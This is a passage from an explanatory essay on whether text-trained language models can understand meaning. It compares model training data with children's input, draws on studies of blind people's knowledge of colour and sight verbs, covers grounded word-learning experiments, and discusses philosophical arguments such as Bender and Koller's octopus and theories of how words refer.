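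The difficulty of going from scrambled training sentences to normal test sentences can't fully explain the models' poor results on verbs, because it affected nouns less. A more serious limitation is that the test measures only whether a model can predict where a verb occurs. Zhu and colleagues accept this and treat a word's distribution as a proxy for its meaning, but anyone who thinks distribution is merely form will reject that proxy.

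Even so, the result weakens the common view that text is only a poor substitute for what children learn from the world. For a verb like "know", sentences may be a better source than scenes, for children as well as for models. But children and models start differently. Gillette and colleagues argued that children first learn a small set of concrete nouns by seeing what people are talking about, then use those nouns to work out sentence structure and verbs. A text-only model learns the same structures without that starting set.

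### How large the input gap is

Warstadt and Bowman's estimate that a child experiences 100 million words by age ten amounts to 10 million a year, which agrees with the recordings from Coral's home. By a common rule of thumb, an English token is about three quarters of a word, so for the text stage of MiMo-V2.6's Pro model:

27 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 20 trillion words

20 trillion words / 100 million words = 200,000

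The model was therefore trained on roughly 200,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. At 10 million words a year, a person would need about two million years to hear that many. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) gives a much smaller figure for ChatGPT, 92,000 years. At the same rate, that would be about 920 billion words, which fits an older model better than a current one.

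The ratio overstates how inefficient models are at learning language, because most of those 20 trillion words are for learning things other than English. Models also learn about tax law, organic chemistry, computer code and dozens of other languages, which together are more than any ten-year-old knows. BabyLM gives a fairer comparison for grammar alone, and the gap there nearly disappears on some tests. It is also unclear how to count a child's input. If children replay their days in their sleep, as the First 1,000 Days models did, they process more speech than they hear, but even 40 times as much would leave a ratio of 5,000.

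Caroline Rowland, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute, and her colleagues have proposed an explanation for the remaining gap. In *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; first online June 2025), they argue for a constructivist account, in which children build their language system from what they experience. According to the institute's summary, the difference lies in how children learn rather than how much they hear. A child gets coordinated signals from several senses at once, as when she hears "spoon" while she sees the spoon, feels it and bangs it on the table. She also seeks out experiences, by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something until somebody names it. As she learns to walk and talk, she can reach different things and hold different conversations, so her input changes with her abilities.

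This explanation is plausible, but it is a framework for building theories and doesn't test the causes separately. The First 1,000 Days models provide a partial check, because they had no sight, no touch and no way to influence what they heard, and they still learned phonemes and thousands of word forms from about as much speech as a child hears. So children probably don't need the other ingredients to learn sounds efficiently. Rowland and colleagues' explanation would have to apply mainly to later learning, such as what the words mean.

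### Whether inefficiency counts against understanding

A model's need for trillions of words might be a sign that it is collecting separate associations where a child grasps a general point. Similarly, if a pupil needed ten thousand worked examples to learn long division, his teacher would suspect that he was memorising answers, because the method takes only a few lessons to learn. The suspicion about models is reasonable, but it concerns what a model has learned, which researchers can sometimes check by examining its internal workings.

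The small network that learned to add went through its 3,800 training sums about 10,000 times before it could do new ones reliably. A pupil who needed that much practice would be a very poor learner, yet Nanda and colleagues found that the network had ended up with a general method. Slow learning can still lead to understanding, and a person who takes 30 years to learn Polish may understand it perfectly well.

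Fast learning doesn't guarantee understanding either, so efficiency is a poor measure of it. Coral's model learned word forms at a child's pace from a child's experience, but nothing suggests it learned what any of them meant. The contest models trained on 10 million words learned to combine "a" and "the" freely with nouns, but their use of the two words depended little on what the speakers had in mind.

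So the ratio of 200,000 doesn't support the claim that understanding from text is impossible. Supporting it would require evidence that learning from text levels off below understanding, however much text there is. Quantity could also matter in practice, because a model that only reads couldn't learn an ability that needed a thousand times more text than exists. But the amount of text that an ability needs isn't fixed. On the test with "a" and "the", models that had read the same number of words got very different results, whether because of their design or the texts they had read.

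Gillette and colleagues' account of how children begin to learn words gives the better reason to expect a limit. If words can acquire meaning only by building on a first set that the learner has connected with things she perceives, then more text would never make up for the lack of that set. Even a model that learned from as few words as a child would face this limit, because it would still lack the perception needed to form the first set.

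## Testing whether lack of perception matters

A child born blind can learn about cups by holding them and dogs by hearing them, but she can't touch or hear what "red" or "sparkle" describes. Most of what she learns about such words has to come from what people say, so for these words she is in much the same position as a text-only model.

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts his example of a blind man who learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks that "yellow" describes how they feel to the touch. Psychologists call blind people's tendency to mention how things look "verbalism", which Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues discuss in *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (2012). The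 word has often implied that blind people who talk this way are repeating phrases that mean nothing to them, much as people now say language models do.

### Words for seeing

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl they call Kelli (*Language and Experience*, 1985). When someone told her at about age three to "look up", she kept her head still and reached upwards. Sighted children tilted their heads back, even when blindfolded. When Kelli was told she could touch a table but not look at it, she just tapped it, and when told she could look at it, she ran her hands all over it. She therefore took "look", when applied to herself, to mean exploring with her hands.

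She didn't think everyone looked with their hands, though. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that at four she knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing.

Kelli's mother often said "look" when something was within her daughter's reach, but she also said "hold" and "give" at such moments. Kelli therefore couldn't tell from the situation which of these verbs was about perception. This finding helped lead Gleitman to propose that children use sentence structure as a clue to a verb's meaning.

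*There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (Bedny et al., 2019) compared how blind and sighted adults judge the meanings of verbs of sight and light. Both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief. They also distinguished a flash, which is bright and may repeat, from a glow, which is dim and steady. Locke's blind man could not have made these distinctions, which are most of what anyone needs to use the verbs correctly.

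### Animals that blind people have never touched

Verbs of sight might be a special case, because people use them all the time. Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people know what particular animals look like, including some, such as hippos, that hardly anybody touches. Twenty adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted 30 cards with animals' names on them, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how consistently sighted people described their piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer different words.

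| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest aspect of appearance to put into words. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white pile and the pig and the flamingo in a pink one, but the blind group's piles had no such pattern.

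Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, which related animals tend to share, but not for colour, since two birds can differ as much as a crow and a swan. The blind participants even seem to have tried it with colour, because their colour piles correlated slightly with the animals' evolutionary relationships (0.21), while the sighted group's didn't (0.03). This kind of inference also fails at finer levels of detail. Only the sighted participants recognised that the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig have similar skin, and only they judged bears to be larger than cows.

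Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in a letter titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. Their objection is fair, because sighted people have little reason to tell one another that elephants are grey, even though it is easy to describe. Blind people can learn the colours that people do mention, and most agree that school buses are yellow, but they may not use this knowledge much. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups.

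When there is a reason for an object's colours, blind people can sometimes infer something about them too, from what the object is for. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual, and fruit candies more than painkillers. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

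### What blind people still have

Blind people can learn some of what sight provides through their other senses. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked blind and sighted people to express words in silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for things too big to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one. When participants listed features instead, blind people named fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people.

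*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a similar pattern. Blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for pairs of mammals or birds, such as a crow and a dove, than for pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. This needn't mean that the blind participants understood birds less well. Sighted city dwellers tend to compare animals by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and habitat.

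Blind people show that sight isn't necessary for understanding language, including language about sight, but not that a learner can do without perception altogether. Kelli could connect "look" with something she did with her hands, while a text-only model has nothing of that kind to connect it with.

### Colours and directions in text-only models

Language models are a more extreme case of missing perception. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined how early language models represented colour words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can measure the distance between two words. Abdou and colleagues compared these distances with those in a colour space designed so that distance matches how different two colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to be close together in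 the models too, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary language. They gave models a few examples that paired a small grid of zeros and a single 1 with a word for the 1's position, such as "left". The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could then often use words that weren't in the examples, such as "right". The researchers did the same with colour words and the numerical codes computers use for colours. Those codes appear on many web pages, so a model might have memorised them. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, which changed the correct answers but kept the relations between them. GPT-3 did much better on this than when the answers were assigned at random, so it was probably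 using the relations.

The same is true of senses other than sight. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*, asked GPT models to rate, from written descriptions alone, how similar pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli were. The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. The researchers could use the colour ratings to reconstruct the colour wheel, in which purple lies between red and blue although red and blue are at opposite ends of the rainbow.

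These models are now old, but newer ones can't undo the result. Text contains a lot of information about how things look and sound, because people who could see and hear wrote it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models rely on other people's grounding through text, without having any of their own. Even if that is right, a learner can get a lot of knowledge about colour second-hand, as blind people do.

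### Where text falls short

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. People had rated the words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't ask directly about the senses or the body. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned action with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

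They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons for features unrelated to the senses or the body, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for action. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two groups. The correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's was 0.90 for how pleasant a word is, but only 0.38 for how much it involves the feet and legs.

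Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The first explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the gap, since people write more about the smell of a rose than about what their torso does when they bend to smell it.

Training on images seemed to help. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that ratings of how visual a word is correlated with people's ratings at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In general, the more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-4 also matched people on taste and on sensations inside the body, which pictures don't show. Marjieh and colleagues found that image training didn't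 necessarily bring any special improvement in GPT-4's judgements about colour. A controlled experiment would add images and change nothing else, which neither group could do with commercial models.

The ratings also depend on the rater's experiences, not just on understanding. A blind woman would presumably give "rainbow" a low score if asked how much she experiences it by sight, and her answer would differ from a sighted person's without being wrong. A model has no experiences of flowers to report, so it has to estimate what people would say.

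In Hauptman and colleagues' experiment on how colourful objects are, GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. Like them, it gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. When asked about instruction manuals, it explained that most of the ones it had seen used a base colour, an accent colour and black text. GPT-4 has no eyes, so this explanation is another case of a model producing what a person would say. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images as well, so it may not be a clean example of learning without pictures.

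Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic about what models can learn from text. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025), they report that models trained only to predict language developed a structure of concepts that matched people's judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity. This is compatible with the models' weak ratings for the senses and action, because a structure of concepts can be right overall but poor on particular features.

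*The Grounding Gap* (2026), the newest comparison, covers more recent models. It repeated two experiments in which people say what comes to mind for abstract concepts, such as "justice", and gave the same task to 21 models. The properties the models came up with differed greatly and consistently from those people gave. Yet when the researchers looked inside some of the models, from Google's Gemma family, they found evidence of features related to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may have the information but not use it as people do when the question is open. A lack of images is unlikely to explain this, since many current models have learned from images and an abstract concept like justice can't be photographed.

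### A model that learned words from a baby's camera

Experiments that add perception to small models make it easier to isolate what perception contributes. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

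One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the lists more similar if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar otherwise. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula. For each frame, the model in effect has to guess which utterance in a batch went with it:

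probability of an utterance = e^(its similarity to the frame / 0.07) / sum of e^(similarity / 0.07) over all utterances in the batch

loss = −log (probability of the utterance that actually went with the frame)

Suppose a batch has only two utterances. The right one has a similarity of 0.5 to the frame, and the wrong one has 0.4. The model then gives the right one a probability of about 0.81, so the loss is about 0.2. The loss has the same form as in next-token prediction, but the model matches words with pictures instead of with other words. This matching is also a version of what the babies in Smith and Yu's study did when they worked out which shape was the "bosa".

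To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from Sam's videos, only one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also trained a model on the same frames and utterances but paired them at random, and it scored 26.7%. The model therefore learned what the words referred to from how the frames and utterances were paired, and neither the language nor the pictures would have been enough alone.

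The model recognized "sand" and "car" well but did poorly on "hand", partly because people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand. On photographs of single objects against a white background, which looked unlike Sam's home, it averaged only 34.7% over 64 words. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with text from the web, scored 99.4%. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist, pointed out in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that the study covered only nouns for physical things, whereas children also learn verbs and abstract words. The model also received written words instead of sound, and it benefited from Sam's choices about where to look and go but couldn't make any itself.

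Vong and Lake later repeated the experiment with data from three children, including Sam, and tested the models on 41 words. The best model for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from the model trained on data from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

### Seeing well and hearing the right sentences

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used far more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children. They kept the word-learning method simple and varied the quality of the model's vision. The model scored 81.6% on 60 common objects when its vision network had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images, without any words. It did much worse when its vision network had learned only from the children's videos, regardless of the amount of data. This gap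 remained when the test pictures came from children's cameras, so the internet images didn't help only because they resembled the test pictures.

Most of the useful information came from a small share of the utterances. By an automatic count, about 10% referred to something visible in the frame. A model trained on just those scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all the utterances, and a model trained on the rest did badly. A child who can tell when her father is talking about the thing in front of her could presumably concentrate on such utterances, but these models had no way to do that.

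Even this much video was less informative than speech alone about how words relate in meaning. Frank and colleagues compared the models with adults' ratings of how closely pairs of nouns are related. The best model trained with pictures reached a correlation of 0.31, while a simple program that learned only which words occur near one another in the same speech reached 0.45. The pictures still contributed something that the words didn't, because the models' results remained correlated with people's ratings after the researchers controlled for the text-based program's results.

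Pictures thus helped the models pick out a ball but helped less with learning that balls go with bats. The models also started to learn from very little data and improved gradually, whereas one-year-olds know few of the test words but learn very fast over the next year. Frank and colleagues conclude that connecting words with pictures doesn't by itself explain this acceleration.

### Adding pictures to small language models

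In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024) trained several kinds of language model with and without pictures, on different amounts of text. The pictures made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text, and information from neighbouring words sometimes cancelled out the benefit. This fits the small gains from pictures in Bylinina's experiment. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry in the track for pictures and text beat the organisers' own models.

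On the tests Zhuang and colleagues used, text-only models mostly caught up, with enough text, to models also trained on pictures. If pictures contained something essential to word meaning that text can never supply, we would expect text-only models to stay behind however much text they were trained on. The result suggests that pictures affect how fast a model learns about words more than what it can eventually learn. But the methods of combining pictures with text may have been poor, as the researchers suspect, and tests written for language models may miss much of what a model can learn from pictures.

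### How a model connects a word with a scene

A model that gets information about its surroundings might use it only in a shallow way, by remembering which words tend to accompany which scenes. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested this by looking inside small models in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They trained the models by ordinary next-token prediction on transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and another for speech, so nothing in the tokens themselves linked the "book" in the scene to the "book" that people talked about.

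The researchers then measured how much a matching scene helped the model to predict the spoken word:

gain = log (probability of spoken "book" when the scene contains a book / probability of spoken "book" when the scene contains something else)

In transformers, the gain rose steadily during training. At first, it was largest for words whose two tokens had often appeared close together. Later, how often they had done so mattered less, although the gain was still growing, so the models had learned more than a list of common pairings. An older type of network, which compresses everything it has read into a single summary, hardly learned the connection.

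Wu and colleagues traced the connection to a handful of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads, in the middle layers, carried information from the "book" in the scene to the position where the model was about to predict a spoken word. Switching them off, about seven on average, raised the model's loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which makes the word roughly half as likely. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference.

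In this version of the experiment, the "scene" was made of words, so the heads connected words with other words. The researchers then repeated it with photographs and conversations about them, using a vision network that had never learned from text. They found the same kind of heads, though the effect was somewhat smaller. So next-token prediction can produce a specific mechanism for using what is in a picture to choose a word, without anyone building it in. A text-only model could have the same mechanism but be able to use it only on text.

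### Whether the loss is local or general

The strongest evidence that a lack of perception leaves only specific gaps in knowledge comes from the blind participants who couldn't sort animals by colour. They agreed closely with sighted people when sorting animals by where they live (a correlation of 0.83) and what they eat (0.78). So people can be unaware that elephants are grey without being confused about elephants in general, which suggests that they don't have to see an elephant to have a proper concept of one. The details blind people tend to lack are visual ones that they can't infer and that other people rarely mention.

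The gaps in text-only models are larger, but they also seem concentrated in particular areas. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant thousands of words are matched people's almost exactly, but its ratings of how strongly words relate to the feet and legs matched poorly. Text supplies most of the relations between concepts, including those between colours, and is sometimes a better source than pictures. Perception supplies details that writers leave out and, above all, the ability to recognise things. A model that had read a great deal about balls still couldn't find one in Sam's living room without some way to take in pictures and connect them with words.

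This makes it less likely that every learner needs a first set of words tied to things she has perceived. Kelli had such a set, which she could have built through touch and hearing, but the early text-only models had none and still represented red as closer to orange than to blue. So the first set isn't necessary for learning how colours are related, though it may still be necessary for talking about the colours themselves, because a learner could know every relation between "red" and other words and be unable to pick out a red cup.

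## Testing whether words learned only from text can refer to things

A learner that couldn't pick out a red cup might still be referring to a colour when it used the word "red", or the word might be connected only to other words. Some philosophers and linguists argue that words learned only from text can never be connected to anything else. If they are right, more text and computing power can't change that, which makes their argument the most serious case for saying that language models only mimic.

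### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with Chinese books and rules for using them. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters, and sends out answers so good that the people outside think he is fluent. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than this man does. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

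Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, complain that Searle never explains what understanding is. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question: how could the symbols in a computer mean anything, apart from what people read into them? He called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined only by more characters she doesn't know.

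Harnad thinks only some words need their own link to the world. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. The learner has to connect those 1,000 to the world directly, by being able to recognise and handle things such as apples. These words play much the same role as the first concrete nouns in Gillette and colleagues' account of how children learn words.

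### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent that the expression can convey. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that a listener should open a certain window. Understanding an expression means working back from it to the intent, which takes more than knowing what the words normally mean. If a photographer asks a man to "do a Napoleon", he has to work out that she wants him to put his hand inside his coat.

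Bender and Koller conclude that a language model can't learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains only the expressions. They say the same of the standard meanings of words, which also connect language with something outside it.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

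Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think that the octopus would now fail to pass as B. When they sent a similar plea to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", which didn't answer the question.

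Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They think it would be ridiculous to ask this model what a program will output, because its training data doesn't show what programs do.

### Whether text contains only form

The characters in a text file can carry information about things other than text. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, compares meaning to a hidden variable, which a learner never observes but can infer from its effects. Suppose a statistician knows how many ice creams a man ate each day for a year, but has no weather records. She could work out that there were two kinds of day, that each kind tended to come in runs, and which kind each day probably was. She would then need to be told about only a day or two to learn which kind was hot. Michael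 acknowledges that this works only if she makes the right assumptions about what is hidden.

Michael applies the idea to colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word falls on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, but doesn't know what "light" or "warm" means. Then it comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and cool things. It can now recognise lavender, although nobody has shown it that colour. Michael thinks the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender agreed in an online discussion that a small "toe hold" in the world could help a learner a great deal. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a modest toehold by showing it a few examples of words such as "left".

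Real Java code also contains clues to what the code does. Programmers write tests such as "assertEquals(f(3), 9)", which checks that the function f gives 9 when its input is 3. To predict the 9 reliably, a model has to work out what f does. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn from such tests, but only if its designers equip it to recognise them, which they count as partial grounding. Michael replies that a model trained to predict the next token has to deal with these tests anyway. Jin and Rinard's model had similar clues in the examples that came with each program.

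Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who saw only lights moving across the sky and held wrong theories about them for centuries before finding the right one. A preference for simple theories helped, because Copernicus's first models were simpler than the best Earth-centred models but predicted the planets' positions less accurately. The octopus could similarly look for the simplest world that explains the messages. It might start with words that people use more often when the tide is high, or with a number such as π, which is the same underwater as on land.

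The comparison makes it plausible that a learner could infer a lot from text, but doesn't show that it will. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the simple law behind them. Astronomers also knew from everyday life what motion is.

After GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with answers including seven, six and ten, Bender and Koller made one easily checked prediction, that the problem was beyond any pure language model. The same year, the blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and, with some coaxing, give reasonable advice about bears. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller had underestimated how much a learner can reconstruct if it favours the right kinds of explanation. Michael points out that their general claim survives, because it is only that some unspecified test would expose the octopus. But leaving the test unspecified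 also makes the claim weak.

Still, a learner can't work out from text alone which side the word "right" refers to. In an exact mirror image of our world, most people would also write with the hand they call "right", and their books would be word for word the same as ours. A learner that had only the books couldn't tell which of the two worlds they came from, and "right" refers to opposite sides in the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that a network of relations can be matched with the world in many ways. The relations between words therefore can't determine by themselves what the words are about.

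### Meaning as relations between concepts

How much this matters depends on what meaning is. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the conceptual role view, which holds that meaning comes largely from connections between concepts. If they are right, researchers can't tell from the training data alone whether a model has grasped meanings, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

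There must be more to meaning than reference, since "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that the meaning of words such as "and" and "but", which don't name anything, may consist entirely of relations. On this view, the octopus would partly grasp "coconut", because it could know that coconuts grow on trees and have hard shells.

However, conceptual role doesn't explain why "horse" refers to horses. Novelists could write as much about unicorns as farmers have written about horses, with just as many connections between the words, and the word "unicorn" still wouldn't refer to anything, because unicorns don't exist.

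### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the history of words to address this question. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who sends a friend the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

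Luke doesn't need to know much about Peano to refer to him. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained this same mistake. His belief would fit Gödel better than Peano, but his message would still be about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by externalism, a view associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. As in Chalmers's example of Obama, a chain of speakers leads from Luke back to Peano.

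Speakers can also rely on experts to fix what their words refer to. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, so her word refers to beeches even though she couldn't identify one. Her word gets its reference from a community in which some people can tell the two trees apart.

The same reasoning applies to the mirror-image world. Its people use "right" for the side we call "left", because their use of the word began with their own hands and roads. A model trained on our books has learned a word whose use began with our hands and roads. The model may be unable to tell which side is which, but its word "right" can still refer to our right. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that sceptics overlook this history when they say that a model's input is only form.

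Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. A model's words refer only if it is part of the language community in the relevant way, which might require an intention to use words as other people do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam himself required something like this. The intention can't be to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. It also can't require conscious thoughts about language, since small children don't have them when they say "Grandma". Mandelkern and Linzen think an unspoken readiness to follow others' use may be enough, and leave open whether models have it. Even if models do, they might not intend to inform or persuade anyone.

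Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, which he somehow learns to use well. If he writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The case shows that isolation needn't prevent reference, if one accepts that Izzy could learn language at all. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and it is hard to imagine him without assuming that he wants to get out. A sceptic could say that Izzy is a speaker because he has wants and intentions, and that models have none.

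Names that a model invents are harder to explain by history. Suppose a programmer asks a model to find the faults in her code and give each one a nickname, and it calls one of them "Gremlin". No earlier speaker used "Gremlin" for that fault, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem. They defend the idea that most of a model's text gets its meaning from human writing, much as a photocopy does, but think that new names challenge it. One solution is that the model has beliefs and intentions, in an undemanding sense that doesn't require consciousness. A sceptic could reply that "Gremlin" starts to refer only when the programmer, who certainly has intentions, starts using it.

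### Whether a model's internal states are about anything

Mandelkern and Linzen ask about the words a model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead ask whether the model's internal states, which are vectors (lists of numbers), are about anything in the world, regardless of how people interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem.

They base their answer on theories of how brain states come to represent things. On these theories, a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have been selected, by evolution or learning, because it carried that information. The second condition is needed because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and smoke can't be wrong about fire. A frog's fly detector meets both conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, describes how frogs whose detectors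 reliably picked out flies survived, while those that struck at shadows went hungry. When a frog today snaps at a pellet, its detector has made a mistake, because it was selected for detecting flies.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of communication.

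The second condition is harder to meet. Next-token prediction favours whatever helps match the text, true or false, and Michael sees no reason why a model should distinguish facts from common beliefs or from what schools teach. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore relied mainly on post-training. When human raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them. Those states then have the function of getting facts right, and can fail at it. In a later blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as with the networks that learned to track an Othello board.

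Cojocariu objects that the connection with the world belongs to the raters, and that the model has it only through them. A frog that misses the fly goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model that repeats its raters' mistakes gets rewarded. This is a real difference, except when a program checks the model's answers. Such checks are most common for code and mathematics, where they would do little to connect the word "apple" with apples.

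Harnad thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière have missed his point. He argues that the words must mean something to the model itself, which he thinks would require it to recognise and handle things as a robot might. But Coelho Mollo and Millière are making a weaker claim than the one he rejects. They say explicitly that a system can have states that are about the world without having a mind or understanding anything.

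### Words that children know only from talk

Before they are two, children can also use words to update what they know about something they can't see. In *Thinking of Things Unseen* (2007), Patricia Ganea and colleagues taught toddlers a name for a toy and later told them that it had got wet while it was out of sight. The 22-month-olds could use this to identify the toy, but the 19-month-olds couldn't.

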